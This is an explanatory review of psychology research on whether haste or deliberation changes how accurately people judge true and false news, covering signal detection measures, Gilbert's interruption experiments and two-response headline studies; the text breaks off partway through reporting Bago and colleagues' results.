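# Time pressure, deliberation and the accuracy of judgements about misinformation

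## What is being tested and how accuracy is measured

Misinformation is false or misleading information that circulates as if it were true, such as an invented news story, a false rumour about a vaccine or a conspiracy theory about a celebrity's death. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people believe it. One of the simplest is that people accept plausible claims too quickly, without the thought that might have shown the claims to be false. To test this, researchers hurry some people, give them something else to remember or tell them to think carefully, and then compare how well the groups separate true claims from false ones.

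In the standard task, a person sees true and false news headlines one at a time, usually formatted as Facebook posts, and says whether each is accurate. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, gave each of their American participants 16 true and 16 false headlines, with half of each set favourable to Republicans and half to Democrats. The true headlines came from mainstream outlets, and fact-checking sites such as Snopes had found the others false. Participants answered yes or no to the question "Do you think the above headline is accurate?" and earned five pence for each correct answer. The researchers had excluded headlines that the large majority of people got right or got wrong, and those that many had already seen. Other experimenters ask for a rating on a scale, such as "not at all accurate"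 to "very accurate", and some replace the headlines with trivia statements, conspiracy theories or arguments about climate change.

How well a person separates true claims from false ones is that person's discrimination. Many papers use the word discernment for the same thing.

### Three predictions about thinking

The idea that haste causes error draws on dual-process theories, which divide thinking into fast, effortless intuition and slow, effortful deliberation. In the version Evans and Stanovich defend in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), intuition supplies a default answer that stands unless deliberation intervenes. This version doesn't settle whether deliberation improves the answer, and psychologists disagree about that.

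On the classical account, deliberation corrects mistaken intuitions. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) applied this account to headlines in *Fake news, fast and slow*. If it is correct, more thought should reduce people's belief in false headlines but not in true ones, whether the headline is concordant (it suits the reader's political side) or discordant (it goes against it).

According to the motivated reasoning account, people deliberate to defend their political identity. More thought should therefore make headlines that fit their politics seem more accurate and headlines that conflict with their politics seem less accurate, whether the headlines are true or false. If this is right, teaching people to be more reflective would drive the parties further apart.

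The coherence account starts from the observation that most people cannot check most claims for themselves, such as claims about how Princess Diana died or how a virus spreads. Bago, Rand and Pennycook reason in *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?* (2022) that even someone who sincerely wants the truth can then only compare a new claim with what she already believes. Deliberation therefore improves accuracy if those beliefs are right and reduces it if they are wrong. Judging claims by existing beliefs need not be irrational. When a source of unknown reliability contradicts much of what someone knows about a subject, the more likely explanation may well be that the source is mistaken.

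Party and belief usually go together, so the motivated reasoning and coherence accounts often make the same prediction. Their predictions differ for people whose beliefs are unusual for their party. *Reasoning about climate change* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2023) cites a Pew survey in which 53 per cent of conservative Republicans said that human activity contributes to global warming at least to some degree, while 8 per cent of moderate Democrats said that it does not. If one of those Republicans reads an argument that the warming is natural, the motivated reasoning account predicts that more thinking will make her agree with it more, because she thinks in defence of her party. The classical account predicts that she will agree less, because thinking brings her closer to the scientific consensus. The coherence account also predicts less agreement, because she fits the argument to what she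 already believes. If one of the doubting Democrats reads the same argument, the coherence account predicts that more thinking will make him agree with it more, while the other two predict that he will agree less. Researchers cannot test these predictions if they record party but not prior belief.

### Ways of changing how much people think

Much of the early evidence came from comparing people who differ in how much they tend to deliberate. Researchers usually measure this tendency with the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a short set of questions with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, the bat costs £1 more than the ball, and the task is to work out the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 pence, but the tempting one is 10 pence. People who resist such answers score high. They also tend to know more and to have different first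 impressions, as Bago and colleagues point out in their climate paper, so a correlation between CRT scores and accuracy cannot isolate the effect of deliberation. To isolate it, an experimenter has to assign people at random to think more or less, or get the same person to do both.

Under a response deadline, the claim stays on the screen and the person has to answer within, say, six or seven seconds. When reading time is limited instead, the text disappears after a fixed interval, and the person may then take as long as they like to answer. Both methods can prevent people from reading properly as well as from deliberating. Bago and colleagues set a seven-second limit in their headline study because that was the average reading time in a pre-test, which suggests that slower readers sometimes had to answer before they had properly finished the headline. An error under those conditions could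 come from trusting an intuition or from misreading.

A memory load takes up working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it, without limiting the time they have to answer. Before each headline, a participant might memorise the positions of five dots in a four-by-four grid and keep them in mind until after answering. Because deliberation needs both time and working memory, Bago, Rand and Pennycook combine the load with a deadline in all three of their papers. They also use the two-response method, in which a person answers once under these restrictions, then sees the same item again and answers without them.

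Other techniques are meant to increase deliberation. Researchers can enforce a delay, so that participants cannot submit an answer until ten or twenty seconds have passed, though participants may not spend that time thinking. An instruction such as "rely on reason" gives participants a motive or a reminder to deliberate. Researchers can also have participants work through puzzles or a short training before they see the claims, in the hope that the habit carries over. After such instructions or exercises, however, participants may guess which answers the researcher would consider rational and give those.

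Experimenters often take for granted that these techniques change thinking. Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, tested this assumption by dividing 3,667 British participants among 18 conditions. Everyone took the same five reasoning questions, including the bat-and-ball problem, and people in the control groups answered 2.24 correctly on average. A five-second deadline lowered scores by 0.46 standard deviations and a ten-second deadline by 0.38, even though only 30 per cent of answers in the five-second condition arrived in time. A moderate memory load had a much smaller effect, 0.19 standard deviations. A training exercise that explained three common biases raised scores. Paying for correct answers and asking people to justify their answers also raised scores, but only slightly. Delays of ten and twenty seconds did not reliably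 help, and neither did telling people to use reason.

Two results from that study matter for interpreting experiments on misinformation. First, deadlines increased the tempting errors, as intended, but they also increased errors that are not tempting, such as a price of 9 pence for the ball, so haste produces ordinary mistakes as well as uncorrected intuitions. Second, in the two-response conditions, people's second answers were better than their first but no better than those of people who answered once without restriction. A gain between the two answers is therefore best interpreted as recovery from the initial restriction. These results come from reasoning puzzles, and the effects may not be the same size for news.

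### Separating discrimination from response bias

If a group believes fewer false headlines under a new condition, its members may have become better at telling true from false, or they may just be answering "false" to nearly everything. A general tendency to answer "true" or "false", whatever the claim, is called response bias. A good measure of accuracy has to separate it from discrimination, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. The standard tool for this is signal detection theory, which researchers first developed to study perception, such as how people tell a faint signal from noise.

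The theory assumes that each headline gives the reader some impression of truthfulness. True headlines give stronger impressions on average, but some false headlines seem truer than some true ones. The reader sets a threshold and says "true" to every headline above it. Discrimination is the distance between the average impressions given by true and false headlines, and response bias is the position of the threshold.

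Neither quantity is visible, but both follow from two proportions that are. A hit is a true headline that the reader calls true, and a false alarm is a false headline that the reader calls true. Write *H* for the proportion of true headlines that are hits and *F* for the proportion of false headlines that are false alarms. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. *z*(0.5) is 0, higher proportions give positive values and lower ones negative. The formulas follow from assuming that both sets of impressions follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages *d'* apart, and from measuring the threshold *c* from the midpoint between those averages. The average true headline lies *d'*/2 above the midpoint, so *z*(*H*) = *d'*/2 − *c*. The average false headline lies *d'*/2 below it, so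 *z*(*F*) = −*d'*/2 − *c*. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *d'*, and adding them gives −2*c*.

A *d'* of 0 means that the reader cannot tell true from false. A positive *c* means that the reader leans towards calling things false, and a negative *c* means that they lean towards calling things true. Some researchers reverse the sign of their bias measure. In Sultan and colleagues' statistical model, for example, a negative value means that the reader leans towards "false".

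Three invented readers show how the measures behave. Each judges 16 true and 16 false headlines.

| Reader | Hits | False alarms | *H* − *F* | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 11 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 0.44 | 1.16 | 0.09 |
| Hurried | 10 of 16 | 5 of 16 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Suspicious | 8 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 0.38 | 1.15 | 0.58 |

The hurried reader gets one more headline of each kind wrong than the unhurried reader. Discrimination falls by about a third and bias does not change, as we would expect if haste damages judgement without making people more or less trusting. The suspicious reader believes only two false headlines, half as many as the unhurried reader, and would rank best of the three if we counted only belief in false news. But the suspicious reader also rejects half of the true headlines. This reader's *d'* is 1.15, against 1.16 for the unhurried reader, so the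 two are equally able to tell true headlines from false ones, and the suspicious reader just has a stricter threshold for believing them.

With so few headlines, one person's score is imprecise. One more hit would raise the unhurried reader's *d'* from 1.16 to 1.35, so these experiments need hundreds of participants. A perfect score is also a problem, because *z*(1) and *z*(0) are infinite. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* (Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, 2022) describes two common corrections. One replaces a proportion of 0 with 1/(2*N*) and a proportion of 1 with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of headlines behind the proportion. The other adds 0.5 to every count. With 16 headlines of each kind, the first correction caps *d'* at about 3.7.

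Batailler and colleagues also showed that the method can change a conclusion. They reanalysed two studies in which Pennycook and Rand had compared CRT scores with judgements of political headlines and concluded that lazy thinking explains belief in fake news better than partisan bias does. The reanalysis confirmed that people with higher CRT scores had a higher *d'*. It also found partisan bias in *c*, with people setting a lower threshold for concordant headlines than for discordant ones. That gap did not shrink as CRT scores rose, nor did it grow, as it should if the motivated reasoning account is right. High scorers were also readier to call any headline fake, but this was statistically significant only in the larger study and in the two studies combined.

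If deliberation corrects intuitions, as the classical account holds, *d'* should rise with deliberation. If deliberation serves party loyalty, as the motivated reasoning account holds, the gap between the thresholds for concordant and discordant headlines should widen. Both could happen in the same people, so the two accounts need not conflict. In their paper on headlines, Bago and colleagues read the motivated reasoning account more strongly, taking it to imply worse discrimination as well. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) has since built this separation into a general scheme with three measures: sensitivity to truth, the overall threshold, and a "myside" bias towards information that fits one's views.

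Low CRT scorers are more inclined to answer "true", but Sultan and colleagues did not predict the same of people under time pressure. Lacking time is different from lacking the inclination to reason, people may switch strategy when hurried, and experiments on other topics had found conflicting effects of time pressure on bias.

### Why a plain difference can mislead

Many researchers instead subtract the rate of "true" answers to false headlines from the rate for true headlines, or do the same with average ratings. In the table above, the suspicious reader gets a lower score on this measure (0.38) than the unhurried one (0.44), although their discrimination is almost identical. The score can also hide a difference in discrimination. A reader with 11 hits and 5 false alarms would have the same score as the suspicious reader, 0.38, but a *d'* of only 0.98.

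The problem gets worse with rating scales. In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) illustrate this with Higham's experience of marking essays. He moved from Canada, where an average undergraduate essay received about 70 per cent, to Britain, where 70 is a first-class mark. He had to lower the average for his first batch to about 62, although his opinion of each essay had not changed. A headline's rating likewise depends on both how true the headline seems to the person and how that person uses the scale.

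Such shifts do not cancel out when the average rating of false headlines is subtracted from that of true ones. Higham and his co-authors modelled readers with a constant ability to discriminate, whose impressions of true and false headlines always lay one standard deviation apart, and varied only the cut-offs for the seven points of a rating scale. The difference between the average ratings was 0.997 when the readers spread their answers across the scale, 1.184 with stricter cut-offs, and 2.180 when they mostly chose 1 or 7.

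Their remedy is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate with each point on the scale taken in turn as the threshold for "true". The area under the curve measures how well readers separate true from false, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Across the three imaginary groups the area varied by only 0.019. The ROC curve can also test whether the two bell curves have the same spread, which a yes-or-no task cannot do because it yields a single pair of rates. If the spreads differ, the near-tie between the suspicious and unhurried readers is only approximate.

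Higham and colleagues found a real case in a study of *Bad News*, an online game meant to inoculate players against fake news by having them practise its techniques. After playing, people rated both true and fake posts as less reliable, with a larger drop for the fake ones, and the original researchers concluded that discernment had improved. In the reanalysis, the area under the curve was 0.82 before the game and 0.83 after it, a difference well within chance, while the bias towards low ratings had clearly grown. But when Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) applied signal detection theory to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, they found that inoculation games and videos both improved discrimination. The measurement problem still matters for studies of time pressure, because people in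 a hurry may well use a scale more crudely, jumping to its ends or sticking to its middle, and this could show up in a difference score as a change in accuracy.

### How well people do without a deadline

To measure the effect of time pressure, we need to know how accurately people judge news without it. The best estimate comes from *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a meta-analysis that pools 303 results from 67 papers, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. It uses only neutral conditions, in which the researchers had not tried to improve or disturb anyone's judgement.

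People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.01 to 1.22), and 298 of the 303 results pointed in that direction. This large effect is expressed as Cohen's *d*, the difference between average ratings divided by their standard deviation, which is a different measure from *d'*. It is also a difference score, so the objection of Higham and his co-authors applies. Pfänder and Altay had to use it for most of the papers because these supplied only averages. Where they could get individual answers, they also calculated *d'* and *c*, and their main findings held. The effect was smaller in studies with yes-or-no answers (about 0.91) than in those with the common four-point scale (1.28). In the data on individuals, about 80 per cent of participants rated true news as more accurate than false news. In *Debunking Three Myths About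 Misinformation*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng likewise reject the belief that people are bad at telling true from false information.

Participants recognised false news as false more successfully than they recognised true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations, so their mistakes leaned towards disbelief. Pfänder and Altay use two imaginary studies to show why this leaning needs its own measure. In study A people accept 50 per cent of true news and 20 per cent of false news; in study B they accept 80 per cent and 50 per cent. The difference is 30 points and *d'* is 0.84 in both studies, but *c* is 0.42 in study A and −0.42 in study B, because the people in A are too sceptical and those in B are too trusting. Real participants are more like those in study A, so an experiment on haste that measured only belief in false headlines would miss the more common kind of error.

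Politics affected this scepticism more than it affected discrimination. Across 31 samples, people distinguished true news from false about equally well, whether it agreed with their politics or not. They showed no reliable bias in either direction when judging concordant news, but were too sceptical of discordant news by 0.58 standard deviations. Batailler and colleagues also found this gap in thresholds, but in their results people discriminated somewhat better among concordant headlines.

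It is less certain how well the baseline describes ordinary life. Asking people about accuracy makes them attend to it, and they may be less careful when scrolling through a feed. The choice of headlines matters even more. Nearly all the studies took their false news from fact-checking sites, which may make the falsehoods easier to spot than those people usually see. Three papers, with 10,170 American participants in total, instead used headlines collected automatically as outlets published them, which participants judged soon afterwards. These participants were worse at telling true news from false than those in the other studies, and their bias was reversed, with people believing false news more than they doubted true news.

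## Early experiments that interrupted or slowed readers

In 1990 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues tested the idea that people accept a statement as true in the act of understanding it. This idea, which they took from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, is stronger than the claim that haste lets errors through. On this view, someone who hears that soft cheese attracts armadillos believes it for a moment, and rejecting it takes a second, effortful step. In the terms of dual-process theory, the default answer is always "true". Gilbert and his colleagues contrasted this with a view they attributed to René Descartes, that people first understand a statement without taking it as true or false, and then judge it.

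*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares the two views to two librarians. One puts a red tag on every work of fiction and a blue tag on everything else. The other tags only the fiction, which saves a lot of work if most of the books are factual, but a new novel looks like a factual book until he tags it. The two librarians give the same answers about their books unless something stops them before they have dealt with a new arrival. The first then says that he doesn't know what the book is, while the second takes it for fact.

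If Spinoza was right, interrupting people just after they have understood a statement should make them mistake false statements for true ones, but not true ones for false. If acceptance and rejection are two outcomes of a single step, as Descartes thought, interruption should increase both errors by a similar amount.

### Hopi words, smiling men and crime reports

The researchers wanted to control when people learned that a statement was false, so they used statements that nobody could judge from prior knowledge. In their first experiment, 35 students read 28 statements about invented words, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", which were presented as translations from Hopi, a Native American language. After most of the statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible.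 At the end, the students answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" by choosing "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen".

Students correctly identified true translations about as often with an interrupting tone (58 per cent) as without one (55 per cent). For false translations, interruption reduced correct identifications from 55 to 35 per cent. Students called 33 per cent of the interrupted false translations true, compared with 21 per cent of the uninterrupted ones, but this difference was just short of statistical significance. Each student had only two interrupted translations of each kind, so the percentages are based on little data.

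In the second experiment, 20 women watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man's happiness was real or faked. Interruption cut correct answers about the fakers from 65 to 35 per cent and had no reliable effect on answers about the genuinely happy men. It made no difference whether the women learned that a man was faking before or after they saw his face. Gilbert and his co-authors inferred that people cannot choose to start from disbelief, but the experiment had 18 usable participants and could easily have missed a benefit of the advance warning.

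In the third experiment, which involved no interruption, students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then either judged statements about it or speed-read them. They correctly rejected false statements 75.5 per cent of the time if they had speed-read them about ten seconds earlier, and 83.1 per cent of the time if they had not. This fits Spinoza's view, but it also fits the repetition effect, in which people judge a claim truer because they have met it before, even if they didn't believe it when they first read it.

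*You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) tested whether people act on statements they know to be false. In the first experiment, as described in *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018), students acted as trial judges and read aloud two crime reports as the text crawled across a screen. They knew that statements in black were true and those in red were false. The false statements made one crime seem more serious and the other less serious. Half of the students also had to press a button whenever the digit 5 appeared in a stream of numbers below the text.

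Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* gives the average recommended prison sentences. Undistracted students recommended 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and 6.03 years when they excused it. Distracted students recommended 11.15 and 5.83 years, so the gap grew from one year to more than five. The third experiment comes closest of these early experiments to testing haste itself. The researchers used time pressure instead of a second task and asked how much people liked a college student. The false information also affected hurried readers' judgements.

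Distracted readers of the crime reports also misremembered more of the false statements as true than other readers did, while their memory for the true statements was no worse. But the digits had appeared only alongside the false statements, so these students were not distracted while reading the true ones. Their memory for the true statements is therefore no evidence for Spinoza's asymmetry.

### Statements that people can reject at once

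Later experimenters found kinds of statement for which the asymmetry disappears. *More evidence against the Spinozan model* (Nadarevic and Erdfelder, 2019) summarises a 2005 study by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, which reproduced Gilbert's result with short descriptions of people such as "this person walks barefoot to work", but not with ones such as "this person is liberal". Learning that someone is not liberal suggests that they are conservative, and people can remember that instead of remembering the original statement and that it was false, whereas learning that someone does not walk barefoot to work tells us almost nothing about them. The Hopi translations are an extreme case of this, because people learn nothing from being told that a twyrin is not a doctor.

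In *You don't have to believe* (2009), Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann found the asymmetry for statements people knew little about, such as "toothpaste contains sulfur", but not for statements they could check against firm knowledge, such as "soft soap is edible". They concluded that such knowledge lets people reject a falsehood quickly enough to avoid accepting it first. This is evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, which says that everyone who understands the sentence about soap must believe it for a moment.

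Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. People mistook more false statements for true than true ones for false when the statements were plausible, and the pattern reversed when they were implausible. Ford and Nadarevic (2025) describe the full study, published in 2022, more cautiously. They report that the difference was significant for plausible statements but that its reversal for implausible ones was only a trend. Even without a full reversal, the effect of plausibility is hard to reconcile with a default that doesn't depend on a statement's content.

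Despite these limits, the original result is still relevant to misinformation. The asymmetry appears when a claim is plausible and readers know little about its subject, which is often true of successful rumours.

### Memory or guesswork

The asymmetry might also come from the way people guess. Someone who remembers a translation but has forgotten whether it was true has to answer somehow, and "true" is a sensible guess if most of what people say is true. For a statement that a person recognises, let *m*<sub>T</sub> be the probability that she remembers a "true" label, *m*<sub>F</sub> the probability that she remembers a "false" one, and *g* the probability that she guesses "true" when she has forgotten the label. Then

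$$P(\text{answers "true"} \mid \text{label "true"}) = m_T + (1 - m_T)\,g$$

$$P(\text{answers "true"} \mid \text{label "false"}) = (1 - m_F)\,g$$

Suppose that interruption lowers memory for both labels from 0.40 to 0.30 and raises *g*, the probability of guessing "true" when the label is forgotten, from 0.25 to 0.36. The probability of calling a true statement true stays at 0.55, because the extra guesses make up for the lost memories. The probability of calling a false statement true rises from 0.15 to 0.25. Gilbert and his colleagues took this pattern as support for Spinoza's view, but here it occurs even though interruption reduces memory for both labels equally.

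The signal detection measures suggest a similar mixture in the real data. If we count "true" answers to true translations as hits and "true" answers to false translations as false alarms, interruption lowered *d'* from 0.93 to 0.64, meaning the students became worse at telling the two kinds apart. It also lowered *c* from 0.34 to 0.12, meaning they became more willing to answer "true".

Gilbert and his co-authors had considered guessing as an explanation and rejected it. When students misjudged translations they had never seen, they called them false more often than true (8 per cent against 3 per cent). They also took no longer to answer about interrupted translations than about others, which suggested they were no less sure. The first check doesn't settle the matter, since people may guess differently about statements they recognise than about ones they have never seen. The second relies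 on speed as an indirect sign of confidence.

A more direct check is to let people say that they don't know. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, found that a distracting task increased "true" answers when people had to choose between "true" and "false", but not when they could also answer "unsure".

Nadarevic and Erdfelder repeated the Hopi experiment with 86 German students and used a fuller version of the equations above to separate memory from guessing. Pictures of ringing mobile phones interrupted half of the students while they were reading the labels. The raw answers reproduced Gilbert's result: correct answers about false translations fell from 46 to 36 per cent, while those about true translations stayed at 54 per cent. In this model, however, interruption lowered the probability of remembering a "true" label from 0.42 to 0.25, while the drop for "false"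 labels, from 0.23 to 0.19, could have been due to chance. Interruption also raised the probability of guessing "true" from 0.30 to 0.38.

In a companion experiment with 65 students and trivia statements, interruption reduced memory for both labels, from 0.83 to 0.72 for "true" and from 0.87 to 0.70 for "false". Here even the raw answers did not show Gilbert's asymmetry. Nadarevic and Erdfelder suggest that people store whichever labels are useful to them. Only the true translations help someone learn Hopi, but the trivia group had been told to imagine preparing for a quiz, for which both labels are useful. This explanation is closer to Descartes's model than to Spinoza's, though it fits neither exactly.

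Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, tested whether people's expectations change which labels they remember. They showed 208 people claims about invented brands, with green badges for true claims and red badges for false ones. One group saw mostly true claims and the other mostly false ones. Both groups remembered the two kinds of badge about equally well, but they guessed differently. When people remembered that a claim had a badge but not which one, they guessed "true" 66 per cent of the time in the mostly true group and 26 per cent in the mostly false group. This result counts against the idea that people label only falsehoods, but it provides little evidence about interruption because nobody was distracted or hurried.

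### False statements that work without distraction

The prison sentences are harder to explain as guesses about forgotten labels, because the students were choosing a punishment, not recalling a colour. Defenders of the hypothesis treat results like this as important evidence. The philosophical paper *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* argues that what people take in under cognitive load acts as a belief, because they then reason from it.

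Pantazi, Kissine and Klein tested whether false statements influence people's judgements even without distraction. In their first experiment, 74 Belgian students listened to crime reports in which one speaker read the true statements and another read the false ones. Half of the students also had to count forms of the French verb *avoir*. Both groups judged the criminal more harshly when the false statements made his crime seem worse, and the effect was about as large in undistracted students (0.57 standard deviations) as in distracted ones (0.48). Counting verbs made students' memory worse in general, but it didn't specifically make them misremember false statements as true.

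A second experiment, with groups of 23 and 20 students, followed the 1993 procedure closely and again found a clear effect of the false statements in both groups. It is weak evidence that distraction makes no difference, because the groups were small and the distracted students responded correctly on only 18 per cent of the digit trials, so many of them may have neglected that task.

The finding that undistracted people use statements they know to be false is more secure, because a third experiment reproduced it with equal numbers of true and false statements and no distraction. Pantazi and her co-authors conclude that the error probably arises after comprehension, when people remember what a statement said but forget whether it was true. If so, extra time while reading would not be enough to prevent it. When the researchers presented the statements one by one in a list instead of as a story,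 the tendency to remember false statements as true largely disappeared. People may therefore find it harder to discount a falsehood in a continuous news report than in a single headline.

### Reading slowly after witnessing an event

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told participants which statements were false. They were testing whether people could remember and use that information, much as a social media user has to remember a fact-checker's warning, rather than whether people could work out for themselves that an unlabelled claim was false.

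Experiments on eyewitness memory come a little closer, because nobody points out the false details. People watch an event, read or hear an account of it that contains some errors, and later take a memory test. Many report false details from the account. A person who saw a stop sign, for example, may remember a give-way sign after reading about one. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, in *The misinformation effect*, reproduced a classic 1978 experiment online, using a video of a car accident made in the game *Grand Theft Auto*. They describe the effect as robust but its causes as disputed.

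In *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information* (1986), Tousignant, Hall and Loftus had people read an account that contained errors about an event they had seen. Those who naturally read slowly were less likely to adopt the errors. Slow readers may differ from fast ones in other ways, so the researchers also told some people to read slowly and others to read quickly. Those told to read slowly noticed more discrepancies between the account and what they had seen, and they resisted the misleading details better. The researchers' explanation is that readers who notice a conflict with their own memory can reject the new detail, and that slow reading gives them more chance to notice. The instruction to read slowly may also have made people more careful in general.

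Removing distractions did not give the same protection in a study by Fiedler, Walther and colleagues (1996), which Pantazi and her co-authors describe. Participants saw the inside of a flat and then read true and false statements about it. They later remembered seeing things that only the false statements had mentioned, whether or not a second task had distracted them. Where slow reading does help, it helps people who can check the account against their memory of the event. Someone reading a headline has rarely seen what it describes and has to rely on general knowledge and on how plausible the story seems.

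## Political headlines judged twice, first in haste

Psychologists disagree about whether careful thinkers are more or less partisan than other people. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people reason partly to protect their standing among those who share their politics. One voter's mistaken belief about gun control has almost no effect on gun policy, but she can lose her friends' trust by holding a belief they regard as disloyal. She may therefore benefit from using her reasoning skills to reach her side's conclusion, and skilled reasoners should be better at this than others.

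Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested the idea in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* by showing 1,111 American adults a table of four numbers. Some participants saw the results of a skin-cream trial, which counted the rashes that got better or worse with and without the cream. Others saw the same numbers presented as counts of cities where crime had risen or fallen, with or without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

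To answer correctly, participants had to compare the ratio of people who improved to people who got worse among users of the cream with the same ratio among non-users. If, for example, 200 users improved and 80 got worse, while 100 non-users improved and 20 got worse, then non-users did better, by 5 to 1 against 2.5 to 1. Someone could wrongly conclude from these numbers that the cream works by noticing only that most users improved, or that twice as many users as non-users did. The researchers chose numbers for which both shortcuts gave the wrong answer, and 59 per cent of participants got it wrong.

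People with higher numeracy (skill with numbers and the inclination to use it) did much better on the skin-cream version. On the handgun version, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the participant's politics. Among people with low numeracy, those whose side the data favoured were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer than those whose side the data went against. Among people with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points. This 20-point increase has a margin of error of 16 points, so its size is quite uncertain.

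Kahan and colleagues attribute this to selective effort. Even a numerate person accepts the tempting wrong answer if she likes it, but if she doesn't, she checks the numbers again and finds the mistake. On this explanation, numerate people become more polarised because they correct only the errors they dislike, and thinking doesn't lead anyone to a wrong answer.

### Reflective people and false headlines

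Pennycook and Rand, in *Lazy, not biased* (2019), looked for the same polarisation in judgements of news and didn't find it. They correlated CRT scores with ratings of true and false headlines in two studies with 3,446 online participants. If reflective people use their ability to defend their party, they should find false headlines that favour it more convincing than less reflective people do. But among people who preferred Hillary Clinton to Donald Trump, those with higher CRT scores tended to rate false pro-Democratic headlines lower (correlations of −0.25 and −0.20 in the two studies). Among those who preferred Trump, the correlations for false pro-Republican headlines were −0.08, which could be chance, and −0.14. High scorers were better at separating true headlines from false ones whichever side the headlines favoured, though the correlations were modest (0.10 to 0.28).

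Reflective people were more likely than others to believe plausible headlines and to reject implausible ones. For each headline, Pennycook and Rand calculated the correlation between participants' CRT scores and how accurate they thought the headline was, then compared it with how plausible a separate group had found the headline. The two measures had a correlation of about 0.8 among supporters of either candidate, and the headline's political slant made no reliable difference.

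Invented stories may be too absurd for motivated reasoning to have much effect on whether people believe them. Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond “fake news”*, therefore added hyperpartisan headlines, which describe real events in a slanted or misleading way. They recruited 1,973 Americans in two samples and asked about half of them to judge accuracy. People with higher CRT scores again tended to discriminate better, and higher scores were not associated with significantly more belief in false or hyperpartisan headlines that favoured the person's own side in any group.

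Results for true headlines were more mixed. Among Republicans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, higher CRT scores were associated with more belief in true pro-Republican headlines (0.22) and less belief in true pro-Democratic ones (−0.21), as the motivated reasoning account predicts. Both correlations were weaker and not statistically significant in the other sample, which matched the national population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. Ross and colleagues concluded that reasoning helps more than it hurts, but allowed that political motives may sometimes make it ineffective.

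Other researchers have found both patterns. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, found that people with higher CRT scores were better at telling true statements from false ones about politics and COVID-19 vaccines, and found no robust link between the scores and bias towards one's own views. But *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* reports two preregistered studies in which more reflective people showed a larger political bias in rating headlines. Most of this evidence favours Pennycook and Rand.

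These correlations don't isolate the effect of deliberation, because people with high CRT scores also tend to know more. Numerate partisans may also have firmer opinions about guns than other partisans, and may judge the evidence by those opinions rather than by loyalty. In a pilot study for their climate paper, Bago and colleagues found that people with higher CRT scores were more polarised in their judgements of climate arguments, but this pattern disappeared once the researchers accounted for prior beliefs about climate change.

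### The procedure

In their headline experiment, Bago and colleagues used the two-response method to vary how much each person thought about the same headline. Participants first had seven seconds to answer yes or no to whether the headline accurately described a real event, while remembering a pattern of five dots. The researchers checked whether they had remembered the dots. Participants then saw the headline again and answered without the time limit or the memory task. Each participant judged 16 headlines, drawn at random from 24 that Pennycook and Rand had used. Eight favoured Republicans and eight favoured Democrats, with four true and four false headlines in each group.

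The deadline is meant to leave time to read but little time to reflect, so its length depends on the material. *Adieu Bias*, which applies the method to short reasoning problems, uses a three-second limit based on a pre-test of how long people needed to read the text and click on an answer.

The researchers planned for 600 people to judge each headline twice and for another 400 to judge each headline once, without a deadline or a memory load. The second group showed how people judge the headlines when they aren't hurried, and allowed the researchers to check whether giving a hasty answer affects the answer that follows.

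### What changed on the second answer

Bago and colleagues analysed the answers with logistic regression, which models the odds of a "yes", meaning the number of yes answers for every no. Without the terms for politics and the adjustments for individual participants and headlines, the model is

$$\ln(\text{odds of yes}) = a + vV + rR + bVR$$

Here *V* is 1 for a true headline and 0 for a false one, and *R* is 1 for the second answer and 0 for the first. Moving from the first answer to the second multiplies the odds of a yes by *e*<sup>*r*</sup> for false headlines and by *e*<sup>*r*+*b*</sup> for true ones. Dividing the factor for true headlines by the factor for false ones gives *e*<sup>*b*</sup>, a ratio of odds ratios. If reconsidering made people equally more sceptical of true and false headlines, *b* would be 0. A positive *b* means that people became better at telling them apart.

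In a pre-test, 623 people judged non-political headlines, so that no one had a partisan reason to believe or doubt them. The interaction coefficient *b* was 0.47 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.65), which gives a ratio of about 1.60.

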